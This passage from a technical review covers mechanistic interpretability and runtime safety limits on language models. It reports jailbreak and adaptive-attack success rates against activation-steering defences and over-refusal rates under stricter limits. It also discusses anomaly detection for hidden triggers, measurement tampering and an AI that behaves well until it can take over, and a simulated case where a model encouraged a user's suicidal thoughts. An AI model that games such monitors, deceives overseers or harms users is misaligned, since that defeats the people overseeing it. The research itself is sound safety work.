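Here $1-w$ is about 0.0011, so the 0.04% that the autoencoders left unexplained was 33% of everything outside the dominant direction. Across the models that Delisle and Tan tested, this share ranged from 12% to 33%. When they removed the dominant direction before training and added it back afterwards, the error fell by about a third in Qwen-2.5-7B and by less than 5% in the other models.

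A larger autoencoder may remove only part of the error. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the errors of hundreds of autoencoders for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. A linear function of the activations could predict about half of the error, which suggests that this half contains features the autoencoder has not yet learned. With the number of active features held fixed, the remaining, nonlinear part stayed roughly constant in the middle layers as autoencoders grew. When they trained new autoencoders on that part alone, the features were harder to interpret. Larger autoencoders also tended to fail on the same passages as smaller ones.

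The size of the error was more predictable than its direction. A linear formula accounted for 70% to 95% of the variation in size. An operator could use this formula to flag inputs that the explanation covers badly, but not to set an upper limit on the error, because the error on a given input can be larger than predicted.

Restricting the domain helps to some extent. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) reports that autoencoders trained only on clinical text left a smaller error on such text than general-purpose ones did. The remaining error was more nonlinear, and so harder to reduce further.

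An autoencoder can explain most of the variance without finding the right features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested autoencoders on artificial activations generated from 3,200 known features. One standard type explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only three of the features. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four types tested recovered almost exclusively the most common features.

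This is a serious problem for safety, because a feature that detects a rare trigger adds almost nothing to the variance. Suppose a feature is as strong as all the other activations combined when it is present, but appears on only one token in a million. An autoencoder that missed it completely would lose about 0.0001 percentage points of explained variance.

### Several explanations for the same network

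Two different explanations of the same network can both fit its behaviour perfectly. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* gives the example of a network that reads two bits, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and has six components. One outputs $x_2$, two output $x_1$, two output 1 if the bits differ and 0 otherwise, and the last always outputs 0. The network outputs 1 if an odd number of components output 1. The duplicates cancel, so the output always equals $x_2$.

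Of the 64 possible sets of components, 16 give the right output on every input when the rest are removed. Five of these contain no smaller set that also works. One has only the component that copies $x_2$. Each of the other four contains a component that outputs $x_1$ and one that computes whether the bits differ, and recovers $x_2$ from the two. The same network can therefore be described as copying a bit, or as comparing two bits and then undoing the comparison.

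Maxime Méloux and colleagues found the same problem in trained networks in 2025. They trained small networks on simple logical functions so that they could list every candidate explanation. Many different circuits reproduced a network's behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. Starting with an algorithm and looking for it inside the network also failed to give a unique explanation, because several algorithms matched the same network and one algorithm could match it in several places.

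The differences between these sets may not matter for a constraint on outputs. All 16 sets in the example have a residual of zero on every input, so any of them supports the same limit. The differences become important when someone changes the network or monitors its internal states. The first account predicts that removing one of the components that output $x_1$ will change nothing, but the output then becomes 1 whenever the bits differ. The second wrongly predicts the same for the component that copies $x_2$.

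Sparse autoencoders have this problem too. Delisle and Tan trained autoencoders for GPT-2 from several random starting points and ranked the features by how much damage removing each one did. On average, 47 of the 50 most important features in one run had no counterpart in another, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random.

The cause is again the dominant direction. Suppose the activations are $(10, 0)$. An autoencoder can reconstruct them with one feature in the direction $(1, 0)$ at strength 10, or with two features in the directions $(0.8, 0.6)$ and $(0.8, -0.6)$, each at strength 6.25. The second components of the two features cancel. If you remove the first feature, the model receives $(5, -3.75)$ instead, so that feature looks very important. But another training run may split the same direction differently and not have that feature.

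Many current autoencoders limit only how many features may be active, so both solutions are equally good within that limit. A penalty on the features' strengths favours the single feature, because its strength of 10 is less than the combined $6.25 + 6.25 = 12.5$ of the other solution. When Delisle and Tan added such a penalty, the share of the top 50 features that recurred in GPT-2 rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, with almost no loss of accuracy. Removing the dominant direction before training also made the top features much more reproducible. But across whole dictionaries, only 44% to 68% of features recurred.

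Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest choosing between rival explanations by the standards that philosophers of science apply to theories, giving particular weight to simplicity, success in predicting new observations, and being hard to vary. An explanation is hard to vary if no small change would improve its fit to the data by more than it added in complexity. Meeting these standards is a reason to think an explanation is true, but a safety constraint also needs a provable bound on the residual, and an explanation can meet them all without providing one.

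### Backup components

Some components take over a task only when others fail. In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They found three attention heads that copy the name "Mary" to the output. When they disabled all three, the model's preference for the right name fell by only about 5%, because other heads, which they called backups, had taken over.

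Suppose a system adds the outputs of two components. Component A outputs 3, and component B outputs $\max(0, 3-A)$, which is normally 0. If you disable only A, B outputs 3 and the total is unchanged. Disabling only B doesn't change the total either. Someone who tests the system by removing one component at a time would conclude that neither matters, though the total falls to 0 if you remove both.

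Suppose component B is a backup that takes over only when component A is removed. An account that includes A but leaves out B has no residual while the network runs normally, so a constraint on the unmodified network can safely ignore B. But if A contributes to a dangerous ability and a developer deletes A, the account implies that the ability is gone even though B has restored it. The developer would need a bound on the residual of the edited network. Testing every pair of components would expose this backup, but a model with 1,000 attention heads has about 500,000 pairs, and a backup may itself have a backup.

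### Explanations that fail on new inputs

In 2023, Tom Lieberum and colleagues at DeepMind examined how Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights, answers multiple-choice questions. They identified attention heads that pick out the letter of the right answer, and concluded that these heads partly rely on a feature for an item's position in a list. This explanation worked well for the usual labels A, B, C and D, but it explained only part of what the heads did when the labels were random letters.

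The failures can occur much closer to the original inputs. Hadad and colleagues used a verifier to check sampled circuits and found such failures in most of them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite several other studies in which a plausible explanation proved incomplete or did not correspond to anything inside the model.

A one-line network shows why tests can miss this. Let

$$f(x) = x + \max(0,\ 10x - 50).$$

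For any $x$ up to 5, the second term is 0, so the explanation $g(x) = x$ has no residual. At $x = 7$, the explanation predicts 7 and the network outputs 27. No test with $x$ between 0 and 5 would reveal this error, but you can calculate it from the weights. The residual is zero up to 5 and then grows by 10 per unit, so $\rho$ is 20 if the domain extends to 7. An explanation should therefore come with a domain, and someone has to recalculate the residual whenever the domain grows.

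### The difficulty of finding small circuits

Finding the smallest circuit that explains a behaviour can be impractical even with unlimited access to a network's weights. The digit-recognition network that Hadad, Katz and Bassan analysed has 31 neurons, so it has more than two billion possible circuits. Their step-by-step search took about 10 minutes, or roughly 20 seconds per neuron. At that speed, checking every possible circuit would take about 1,300 years.

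A cleverer search can avoid most of these checks, but probably not in every case. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, analysed many versions of the problem for networks made only of MLP layers. Deciding whether any circuit below a given size reproduces the network's output on a single input is NP-complete, like verifying a ReLU network. Requiring the circuit to work on every input makes the problem harder. Adolfi and colleagues also prove that several kinds of approximate answer are hard to find.

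Neuroscience has a similar result. *The PSPACE-hardness of understanding neural circuits* (2020) shows that it is PSPACE-hard to find the smallest set of neurons that can produce a behaviour with all the others switched off. PSPACE-hard problems are thought to be harder than NP-complete ones. It is also PSPACE-hard to find a set that is larger than the smallest by at most a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of neurons.

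Some weaker goals are achievable, such as finding a quasi-minimal circuit, which is one that works and contains at least one component whose removal would break it. Adolfi and colleagues show that such circuits are easy to find by repeatedly halving the range to search, so a network with a million components needs only about 20 checks. But a quasi-minimal circuit may contain many unnecessary components. In the example with two bits, the first five components form a quasi-minimal circuit, although the first alone is enough.

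These results describe the hardest networks, and trained networks may be easier. They also concern finding the *smallest* circuit, which a constraint doesn't need. A circuit twice as large as necessary works just as well for the condition $g \le c - \rho$, if someone can bound both parts. Small circuits matter mainly because people can read them and verifiers can process them. Checking that the circuit matches the network throughout the domain is the harder obstacle, since each of the 20 checks may be a verification problem that no current tool can solve for a large model.

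### Whether partial understanding is worth having

Researchers disagree about how to respond when only part of the mechanism is known. Barez and colleagues distinguish a pragmatic approach, which judges interpretability by how well it performs on safety-related tasks, from an ambitious one, which aims at complete mechanistic understanding.

Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced in December 2025 that it had moved from ambitious to pragmatic interpretability. It now starts with a safety problem, finds a measurable task that stands in for it, and tries the simplest method first. Earlier that year, the team had reduced its work on sparse autoencoders after finding that simple classifiers trained directly on activations were better at detecting harmful requests. Nanda has also argued that interpretability will not reliably detect a deceptive AI, partly because explanations contain errors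 and researchers can't tell whether they have missed something. He still considers it worth having as one imperfect safeguard among several.

Suppose behavioural tests miss 10% of dangerous models and an inspection of the models' internals misses 30%. If the two methods fail independently, only 3% of dangerous models pass both. If every dangerous model that passes the tests also passes the inspection, the inspection adds nothing. The pragmatic case for inspection therefore depends on it catching dangerous models that the tests miss. This is plausible, because a model that behaves well under test may still have activations that reveal the danger, but how often both methods miss the same models has to be measured.

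Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, is more sceptical. In a May 2025 article with Laura Hiscott, he argued that years of work on mechanistic interpretability had produced little of practical use. He compares AI models to other complex systems, such as brains and the weather, which scientists can't reduce to a few simple mechanisms. A terabyte-sized model may be impossible to compress into an explanation a person could grasp. Hendrycks would rather work from the top down, by studying and controlling the patterns of activity across a whole network that correspond to concepts such as honesty.

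The compression argument is strong against explanations that people have to read, but weaker against ARC's plan, which doesn't need readable explanations, and against compact proofs, which don't need complete ones. Hendrycks's complaint about results is harder to answer because neither approach has yet produced a useful constraint on a large model.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in an April 2025 essay that interpretability research was urgent. He expected AI systems equal to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" as early as 2026 or 2027, and thought it unacceptable for humanity not to understand how they work. He described a race between interpretability and the models' capabilities, and wanted a test like a brain scan that could reveal tendencies such as lying or seeking power. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models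 by 2027. An inspection that met this goal would help a company decide whether to release a model, but a safety constraint also has to cover the problems the inspection misses, which may be the ones that a capable model has hidden best.

Leo Gao of OpenAI defended the aim of complete understanding in December 2025, shortly after the Google DeepMind announcement. He believes progress towards it has been better than its critics suggest, and that knowing why a model misbehaves makes it possible to find a fix that also works in new situations. Christiano wants complete explanations for a different reason, which is that a search that has to explain everything can't leave out the mechanism behind a rare failure as unimportant.

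The disagreement is partly about what the understanding is for. Researchers can find a flaw by understanding only the part of the model that contains it, so a partial account is useful if it exposes even one real danger. To show that the model has no flaws of a certain kind, they have to account for the whole network, though not in equal detail. They can leave most of it unexplained if they can prove that the unexplained part never contributes more than the margin allows. Barez and colleagues warn that safety guarantees built on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly, and an unproved $\rho$ is the most likely cause.

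## Limiting internal states while the system runs

Operators can enforce an internal constraint while the network runs by changing any activations that fall outside the permitted set $A$. They still need evidence that activations inside $A$ lead to safe outputs. Unlike testing, this method doesn't require anyone to find a dangerous input in advance, because the check runs on every input the network receives.

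How well a limit on activations works depends on how it was derived. Suppose a layer has two activations, $h_1$ and $h_2$, and the remaining layers output $2h_2$, which is unsafe above 2. In the available examples, $h_1$ and $h_2$ are always equal. A program that learns a boundary from labelled examples could then learn $h_1 \le 1$ as easily as $h_2 \le 1$, since both separate the safe examples from the unsafe ones perfectly. But enforcing $h_1 \le 1$ would not prevent unsafe outputs, because $h_1$ has no effect on the output. You can tell which limit works only by examining the remaining layers or by changing each activation and observing the output.

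A boundary fitted to labelled examples is behavioural evidence about activations. It becomes mechanistic only if someone shows that activations in the region it encloses cause the unsafe output or prevent it.

### A safe region learned from examples

Chen, As and Krause (2025), in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, describe the safe region with linear inequalities. They run a language model on texts with safe or unsafe labels and record one layer's activations $h$ at the end of each text. A small encoder, inspired by sparse autoencoders, converts these into features $z = \max(0, Wh + b)$. The state counts as safe if

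$$\phi_k \cdot z \le \xi_k \quad \text{for every } k = 1, \dots, K.$$

Each inequality keeps $z$ on one side of a flat boundary, and together they enclose a shape called a polytope. Training adjusts the encoder, the directions $\phi_k$ and the thresholds $\xi_k$ to minimise

$$\sum_{\text{safe}} \sum_{k} \max(0,\ m + \phi_k \cdot z - \xi_k) \;+\; \sum_{\text{unsafe}} \max(0,\ m - \phi_j \cdot z + \xi_j),$$

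plus penalties on large weights and on the use of many features. Here $m$ is a margin, and $j$ is the one inequality that the training program assigns to an unsafe example. A safe example has to satisfy every inequality with room to spare, whereas an unsafe one only has to break its own.

Before each new token, a program checks whether the model's internal state $h$ satisfies the inequalities. If $h$ breaks one, the program looks for the closest state $h'$ that satisfies them all, measuring distance by $\sum_i |h'_i - h_i|$. The program runs only a few steps of an approximate search, so the corrected state may still slightly violate the inequalities.

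Chen and colleagues trained the region on three kinds of jailbreak (prompts designed to get harmful answers out of a model) and tested it on nine. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 12.9% to 0.3% for Llama2-7B, from 55.8% to 3.3% for Ministral-8B and from 27.6% to 11.8% for Qwen2-1.5B. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, barely changed. But the corrected Ministral produced incoherent text under many attacks, perhaps because the correction created activations that the later layers don't normally receive.

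A boundary can accurately separate safe internal states from unsafe ones without indicating which change to a state would make the output safe. An ordinary neural classifier of the same size as the polytope labelled activations more accurately on all three models (97% against 91% for Llama2-7B), but steering with it gave a weaker defence.

The inequalities also specialised without category labels, with one reacting mostly to bullying and another to sexual content. This makes the region easier to interpret, but the boundary still depends on the safety labels. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal guarantee, and that the existing theory of learning polytopes needs strong assumptions that are hard to verify.

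### Barrier functions

Control engineers use barrier functions to keep a machine inside a safe region. A barrier function $b$ is positive inside the region, zero on its boundary and negative outside. The controller has to choose its actions so that

$$\frac{db}{dt} \ge -\alpha\, b.$$

Well inside the region, $b$ may fall quickly, but near the boundary it may fall only slowly, and outside it must rise. If this condition always holds, a machine that starts inside the region never leaves.

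Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *BarrierSteer*, apply this to language models. They train small neural networks as barrier functions, so the boundaries can be curved. The "motion" is the change in one layer's activations from one token to the next, $h_t - h_{t-1}$. When that change breaks the condition, their program replaces it with the nearest change $u$ for which

$$\nabla b(h_t) \cdot u + \alpha\, b(h_t) \ge 0.$$

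For example, a single activation could be safe up to 3, with $b(h) = 3 - h$ and $\alpha = 0.01$, the value the researchers mainly used. If the activation jumps from 2.5 to 4, then $b(h_t)$ is −1 and $u$ can be at most −0.01, so the program puts the activation at 2.49. If it jumps to 4 from 3.5, which is already outside the safe region, the program puts it at 3.49, which is still outside. The rule is therefore much better at keeping a state in the region than at bringing one back.

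Several barriers can work together. Tran and colleagues merge them into

$$B(h) = -\frac{1}{\kappa} \ln \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{-\kappa\, b_k(h)},$$

which is never larger than the smallest $b_k$, so if $B$ is at least zero, every barrier is satisfied. The merged barrier is only slightly stricter than the separate ones. With 14 barriers and $\kappa = 100$, the difference is at most $\ln(14)/100$, or about 0.03. In one experiment, the researchers trained a barrier for each of 14 kinds of harm. Qwen2-1.5B gave harmful answers to 22.8% of test prompts without steering, 4.7% with a single barrier (on average) and 0.9% with all 14.

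They also retested the polytope. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded, first for nine standard kinds of attack and then for an adaptive attack, which searches for prompts that work against the defended model.

| Model | Standard: no defence | Standard: polytope | Standard: barrier | Adaptive: no defence | Adaptive: polytope | Adaptive: barrier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 70% | 67% | 53% |
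| Ministral-8B | 51.2% | 23.9% | 0.8% | 74% | 70% | 20% |
| Llama2-7B | 6.1% | 6.9% | 1.3% | 72% | 76% | 2% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9% | 5.4% | 0.7% | 62% | 63% | 25% |

The polytope did much worse on Ministral than Chen and colleagues had reported. This may be partly because Tran and colleagues tested on harmful requests absent from the training data, whereas Chen and colleagues held back a share of the attack prompts. The polytope made almost no difference against the adaptive attack. The barrier helped a great deal on three models, but about half of the attacks on Gemma still succeeded, with large variation between runs. Whenever an attack succeeded, either a state inside the learned region led to a harmful answer or the correction failed to bring the state inside. More generally, both attackers and training programs can optimise a system against checks on its activations, and Barez and colleagues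 list malicious exploitation among the risks of mechanistic interpretability.

Tran and colleagues prove that their correction satisfies the barrier condition, but they note that this guarantee covers activations, not text, and depends on the learned barrier capturing what people mean by unsafe. They label whole responses as safe or unsafe, so even the harmless opening words of an unsafe response count as unsafe examples.

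The analogy with a machine also has a weakness. When a controller corrects a robot's position, the robot's next position follows from the corrected one. But in a transformer, the activations at layer 20 for the next token depend on the earlier layers and the text so far, so a correction at layer 20 can affect those activations only through the token the model chooses next. Tran and colleagues treat their equation as a local approximation and recheck the barrier at every token, but the theorem doesn't show that a real model stays in the region.

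A simple boundary may be enough to classify internal states. *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification* (2026) extends the polytope method and finds that the learned constraints converge to just two planes in the space of autoencoder features. Correcting states may benefit from curved boundaries, since the rate of harmful answers rose from 0.9% to 2.9% when Tran and colleagues replaced their 14 curved barriers with flat ones.

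Stricter limits also make the model refuse more harmless requests. At $\alpha = 0.01$, Qwen refused 29% of the harmless prompts in a test of excessive caution, compared with 28% for the unmodified model. At $\alpha = 1$, it refused 77%, and its MMLU score fell from 56% to 38%. Even at $\alpha = 0.01$, its score on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 25% to 13%. The polytope and two simpler steering methods caused similar drops on that test. The other three models lost less than two percentage points on it under the barrier.

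### A limit along one direction

Some limits are based on a direction in the model's activations that researchers can interpret. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for the direction that distinguishes a chatbot's usual character from the other characters it can play. They had three open models answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, such as a consultant, a ghost or a demon, and averaged the activations for each role. The assistant axis $v$ is the average activation when the model answers as itself minus the average over the roles.

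Activation capping sets a floor $\tau$ on the component of $h$ along this axis:

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\ 0).$$

When $v$ has length 1 and the floor is 5, the formula raises a component of 3 to 5 by adding $2v$, and leaves a component of 6 unchanged. Capping a single layer was not enough, so the researchers capped layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen 3 32B and 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B.

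On 1,100 jailbreak prompts that told the model to play a harmful character, capping cut harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on four tests of instruction-following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. The researchers chose the floor and the layers by comparing many settings on these tests, so the result may somewhat overstate how well the method works. Without capping, these prompts succeeded 65% to 89% of the time, depending on the model, so a 60% cut would still leave roughly a quarter to a third of them working.

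Capping also helped in conversations without a jailbreak. Models tended to drift away from the assistant end of the axis when users described emotional problems or pressed them about their consciousness. In one simulated conversation, Llama eventually encouraged a distressed user's suicidal thoughts. With capping on, its replies to the same messages acknowledged the distress and suggested contact with other people.

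The evidence for this limit is more causal than the evidence for a boundary fitted to labels. When Lu and colleagues pushed activations away from the assistant end of the axis, Qwen began to claim a human life story, including a birth in São Paulo. Pushing towards the assistant end made harmful answers to jailbreaks rarer. But the axis measures how closely the model keeps to the assistant character, which is only loosely related to harm. The roles of angel and demon lie about equally far from the assistant, yet the demon gives more harmful answers. Even with no role to play, the models answered 0.5% to 4.5% of harmful requests. Keeping activations above the floor therefore makes certain failures less likely but doesn't rule them out. Nobody has worked out how the later layers use the axis, and Lu and colleagues doubt that a single straight direction captures the whole character.

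The floor is the 25th percentile of 912,000 recorded responses, which is close to the assistant's average. Capping must therefore adjust many ordinary answers. The benchmark scores suggest that this does little harm, because the adjustment is small and the model keeps running. A false alarm that shut the system down would do much more harm.

A floor calibrated on one kind of input can also be wrong for another. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) reports that thresholds set on English text do not transfer to other languages. If a model's normal state in some language lies below the English floor, capping will alter its answers even when nothing is wrong. If its normal state lies far above the floor, the model can drift a long way before capping takes effect.

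### Flagging an output produced for a different reason

Before setting either kind of limit, someone has to identify a bad region or a good direction. Mechanistic anomaly detection would avoid this step. Researchers would explain why the model does well on data they trust, then flag any new output that the explanation doesn't account for.

Christiano set out the idea in 2022, in the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. In his example, a model predicts what security cameras will show, and its operators want to know whether a diamond will stay in its vault. In the trusted data, the diamond appears on camera because it is there. If a thief swapped in a fake or tampered with the cameras, the model would predict the same pictures, but for a different reason. Normally, the picture stays the same because the cameras keep picking up light from one stable object, and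 that is no longer true if the thief swaps the diamond between two frames.

In formal terms, let $f(x)$ be some property of the model's output, such as how safe the diamond looks, and let $D$ be the trusted data. For a new input $x^*$, the detector asks how much of

$$f(x^*) - \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}[f(x)]$$

comes from the mechanisms that make $f$ vary on $D$. This differs from looking for strange inputs, because a model can handle a strange input in the usual way and an ordinary one in a new way. Hidden triggers would make a good test. The detector sees the triggered input and only has to recognise that the model is treating it differently, which Christiano expects to be far easier than finding the trigger beforehand.

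If the method worked, the constraint would come from the system's mechanism. Whether it kept the system safe would still depend on the trusted data, because the method would treat any harmful mechanism already active on that data as normal.

### Experiments with trusted data

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, introduced four sets of test problems for this idea. One set turns the diamond example into short computer programs. A "robber" and a "protector" run code, and three measurements then check the vault for something shiny, something hard and the word "Diamond". In the simple, trusted programs, the measurements are always right. In the others, all three sometimes pass although the diamond has gone, for example because a hard rock has replaced it and other code has rewritten the shine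 and text checks. The task is to distinguish these cases from real successes without any labelled examples of tampering. On most of the four sets, Roger and colleagues found techniques that beat simple baselines, but none achieved the best possible performance. They wrote the tampering into the data themselves, so no model in the experiments had decided to tamper.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025), from the research group EleutherAI, describes models that were trained to answer correctly when a prompt contains one of 16 "Alice-like" names and to follow a faulty rule when it contains one of 16 "Bob-like" names. A detector learns from easy questions with Alice-like names, then has to pick out the Bob-like cases among hard questions with new names.

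A simple detector records the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of the activations on trusted data and scores a new state by its distance from them:

$$d^2 = (h - \mu)^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} (h - \mu).$$

For a single activation, $d$ is the number of standard deviations from the mean. A more mechanistic detector estimates how much replacing each attention head's output with its average would change the answer, then looks for unusual patterns of influence.

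Johnston and colleagues measured the chance that a random Bob-like case gets a higher score than a random Alice-like one, so that 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On Mistral 7B, the activation and influence detectors both averaged 0.82 to 0.85. On Llama 3.1 8B, the activation detectors averaged 0.74 to 0.76 and the influence detectors 0.64 to 0.73. Results varied widely between tasks. Detection was easy for arithmetic on both models, but on Llama's other five tasks the detectors together averaged no better than 0.53. Llama had not properly learned Bob's rule on three of those tasks, so there was little to detect. Detection also failed on the other two, even though Llama had learned the rule.

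EleutherAI's *mechanistic anomaly detection research update* concludes that none of its mechanistic methods consistently beat baselines that use only activations. According to EleutherAI's *mad research update 2*, detection worked well where the average activations for Alice and Bob prompts were far apart. The successful detectors may therefore have responded to differences between the prompts rather than to differences in why the model gave its answers. Most tasks were easier in an earlier version of the experiment that used only the names Alice and Bob, probably because the name revealed the answer.

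### False alarms on new but harmless inputs

A detector that flags whatever it hasn't seen will also flag harmless novelty. In Filan's 2023 interview with Mark Xu of ARC, Xu imagines an AI that checks the date every day and plans to attack on day 50. If training covers only the first 40 days, any explanation of the AI's good behaviour has to include that this check always gives the same result. The result changes on day 50, so the detector raises the alarm, even if nobody knows what the AI is about to do. But a model trained up to 2023 may contain a harmless step that depends on the year, and the same detector would raise the alarm on 1 January 2024.

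When the input distribution doesn't change, Xu proposes reducing false alarms by collecting more trusted data. If a condition never varied in a million random inputs, it is unlikely to vary on the next, so he puts the false alarm rate at around one in a million. That is right for a single condition, but a network may have many. With $n$ trusted inputs and $m$ conditions that never varied among them, the chance of a false alarm on the next input can be as high as about $m/(2.7n)$. For 100,000 conditions and a million inputs, that is nearly 4%. No such limit applies when the distribution changes, as it does with the date.

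Even a detector with a low false-positive rate can raise far more false alarms than real ones when dangerous requests are rare. Suppose one request in a million is dangerous, and a detector catches 90% of those while flagging 1% of harmless requests. In a billion requests, it would catch 900 dangerous ones and raise about 10 million false alarms. Operators could not investigate them all, so they would have to raise the detector's threshold and miss more of the dangerous requests.

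The detector could avoid flagging harmless novelty if its notion of mechanism were general enough to cover it. Xu gives the example of a model that has learned to add and then receives larger numbers than it has ever seen. The model uses the same procedure, so the detector should not flag it. He hopes that an AI journalist reporting on an unexpected coup would also count as using the same mechanism as before, while one that began inventing reports would not.

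Filan objected that some new situations call for new thinking. An AI that advises an army might never have had to consider a mutiny, and somebody learning chess has to think about things that never came up in other games. You could describe the reasoning broadly enough that these still count as the same mechanism, but then "behave well until there is a chance to take over" would also count as a single mechanism that was already present during training. Xu agreed that the objection was extremely valid.

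Nobody has yet found a definition that draws the line in the right place. In June 2026, Winer wrote that no one had turned mechanistic anomaly detection into a mathematically well-defined conjecture, "let alone provided serious evidence for it". He couldn't say how it would work and didn't think anyone else at ARC could either, although many of his colleagues remain optimistic. ARC has mostly set the problem aside while it tries to explain why models perform well. *MAD Agenda*, an undated plan by another researcher, proposes concrete conjectures that would count as progress if proved or refuted.

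## Designing networks whose mechanism can be checked

The methods described so far are attempts to explain or bound what a finished network does. Developers could also build the network differently, or alter it after training, so that its mechanism is simple enough to check. They could train it with very few connections, turn what it has learned into an ordinary program, or replace some of its parts with programs. All of these make proofs easier, but they reduce performance, sometimes greatly.

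### Training with few connections

In an ordinary network nearly every weight is non-zero, so each neuron connects to almost every neuron in the adjacent layers. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers at OpenAI on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was non-zero.

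They then wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two ways of continuing some code. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could still do it when they froze the rest of the network at its average activations. These circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well.

The circuit that closes a string with the right kind of quotation mark has only nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string.

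Another circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It averages an "opening bracket" signal over all the tokens so far and compares the average with a threshold. Suppose each opening bracket counts as 1 and the threshold is 0.15. After 10 tokens, a nested list with two opening brackets averages 0.2 and a flat list with one averages 0.1, so the model gets both right. After 20 tokens, the nested list averages only 0.1, and the model closes it with one bracket instead of two. With these numbers, the method works only between 7 and 13 tokens.

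Gao and colleagues predicted this failure from the circuit and then confirmed it in the full model by giving it long lists. They also made the model close a flat list with two brackets by putting an unmatched bracket in a comment before the list. Ordinary models of similar ability also failed on the long lists. Deriving safety constraints from a mechanistic model requires this kind of prediction, which identified a limit on the inputs the model could handle before anyone had tested inputs beyond it.

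The circuits don't yet support a guarantee. Freezing the other components at their averages is a fairly weak test. Gao and colleagues found it much harder to keep the circuits working when those components could take any value they take on ordinary text. The parts of a circuit also have connections that the task doesn't use. The four components of the string circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the six channels of the bracket circuit have 283.

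*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models.

*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) limits the number of active neurons instead of the number of weights. Its main model writes children's stories and has 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer, but only the eight strongest can be active on any token. In a test like the one Tigges and colleagues used, a language model given only a short description of each neuron was right 87% of the time about where the neuron fires. It was right 61% of the time for neurons in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well, and guessing would be right 50% of the time.

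For 14 of 15 prompts, 50 neurons or fewer were enough to give the model's chosen word at least 95% of its original probability, and the median was 12 neurons. Each of these circuits covers a single prompt and includes only MLP neurons, so it doesn't explain what the attention heads do.

### Extracting a program and proving things about it

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) proposed in *Provably safe systems* that the most powerful AI systems people deploy should generally not be neural networks. Networks would be used only to discover knowledge and algorithms. AI systems would then convert these into ordinary code, with a proof that the code meets a specification written by people. A simple program could check the proof, even if it were far too long for anyone to read.

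They say the code could come from an AI system that writes down what it knows, as a physicist writes down a law of motion, or from a second system that uses mechanistic interpretability to extract the code from the first system's weights.

In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested the second approach on recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time and update an internal state. For each task, the researchers trained the smallest network that could do it perfectly and simplified its weights. They checked whether its internal states fell into a few clusters that could stand for bits or whole numbers. If so, a program searched for short formulas that connected each state to the next and wrote them out in Python.

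For a network that adds binary numbers, the states formed four clusters, which represented two bits: the current digit of the answer and the carry. If $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the digits being added at position $i$, $s_i$ the digit of the answer and $c_i$ the carry, the extracted program guarantees that

$$s_i + 2c_{i+1} = a_i + b_i + c_i.$$

To prove that the program adds correctly, multiply this equation by $2^i$ and add up all the positions. Every carry except the last then appears once on each side and cancels, which leaves

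$$\sum_{i=0}^{n-1} 2^i s_i + 2^n c_n = \sum_{i=0}^{n-1} 2^i a_i + \sum_{i=0}^{n-1} 2^i b_i.$$

Michaud and colleagues verified the program for binary numbers of any length, although the network was trained only on short ones. They used Dafny, a programming language that checks proofs about code. The proof is about the program, so it protects users only if they run the program instead of the network.

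The method solved 32 of 62 tasks, including 13 that GPT-4 Turbo could not solve from examples. The researchers had already discarded tasks that their networks didn't learn perfectly. Some extractions failed because noise put a few wrong entries into the table of states. Others failed because the network stored information in continuous quantities, for example when it had to find the most common digit so far.

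Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, extract programs from small transformers. RASP is a family of programming languages whose instructions correspond to the operations of a transformer. A transformer can be translated exactly into such a program if its rescaling steps can be replaced with fixed ones, but the program grows exponentially with the number of layers. Huang and colleagues therefore remove the parts that make little difference and replace others with simple standard instructions.

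This often produced short, readable programs for models that could handle longer inputs than those in their training data, but it failed for models that couldn't. Developers might therefore treat a failed extraction as a sign that a model will not generalise, but they would have no program for the models that most need checking.

Huang and colleagues accept a program if it gives the same answers as the network on at least 90% of inputs. A proof about the program may therefore not hold for the network on up to one input in ten. They also show that some of their programs are equivalent to programs in C-RASP, a simpler language based on counting. *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)* (2026) provides tools that automatically shrink C-RASP programs or construct them from partial specifications.

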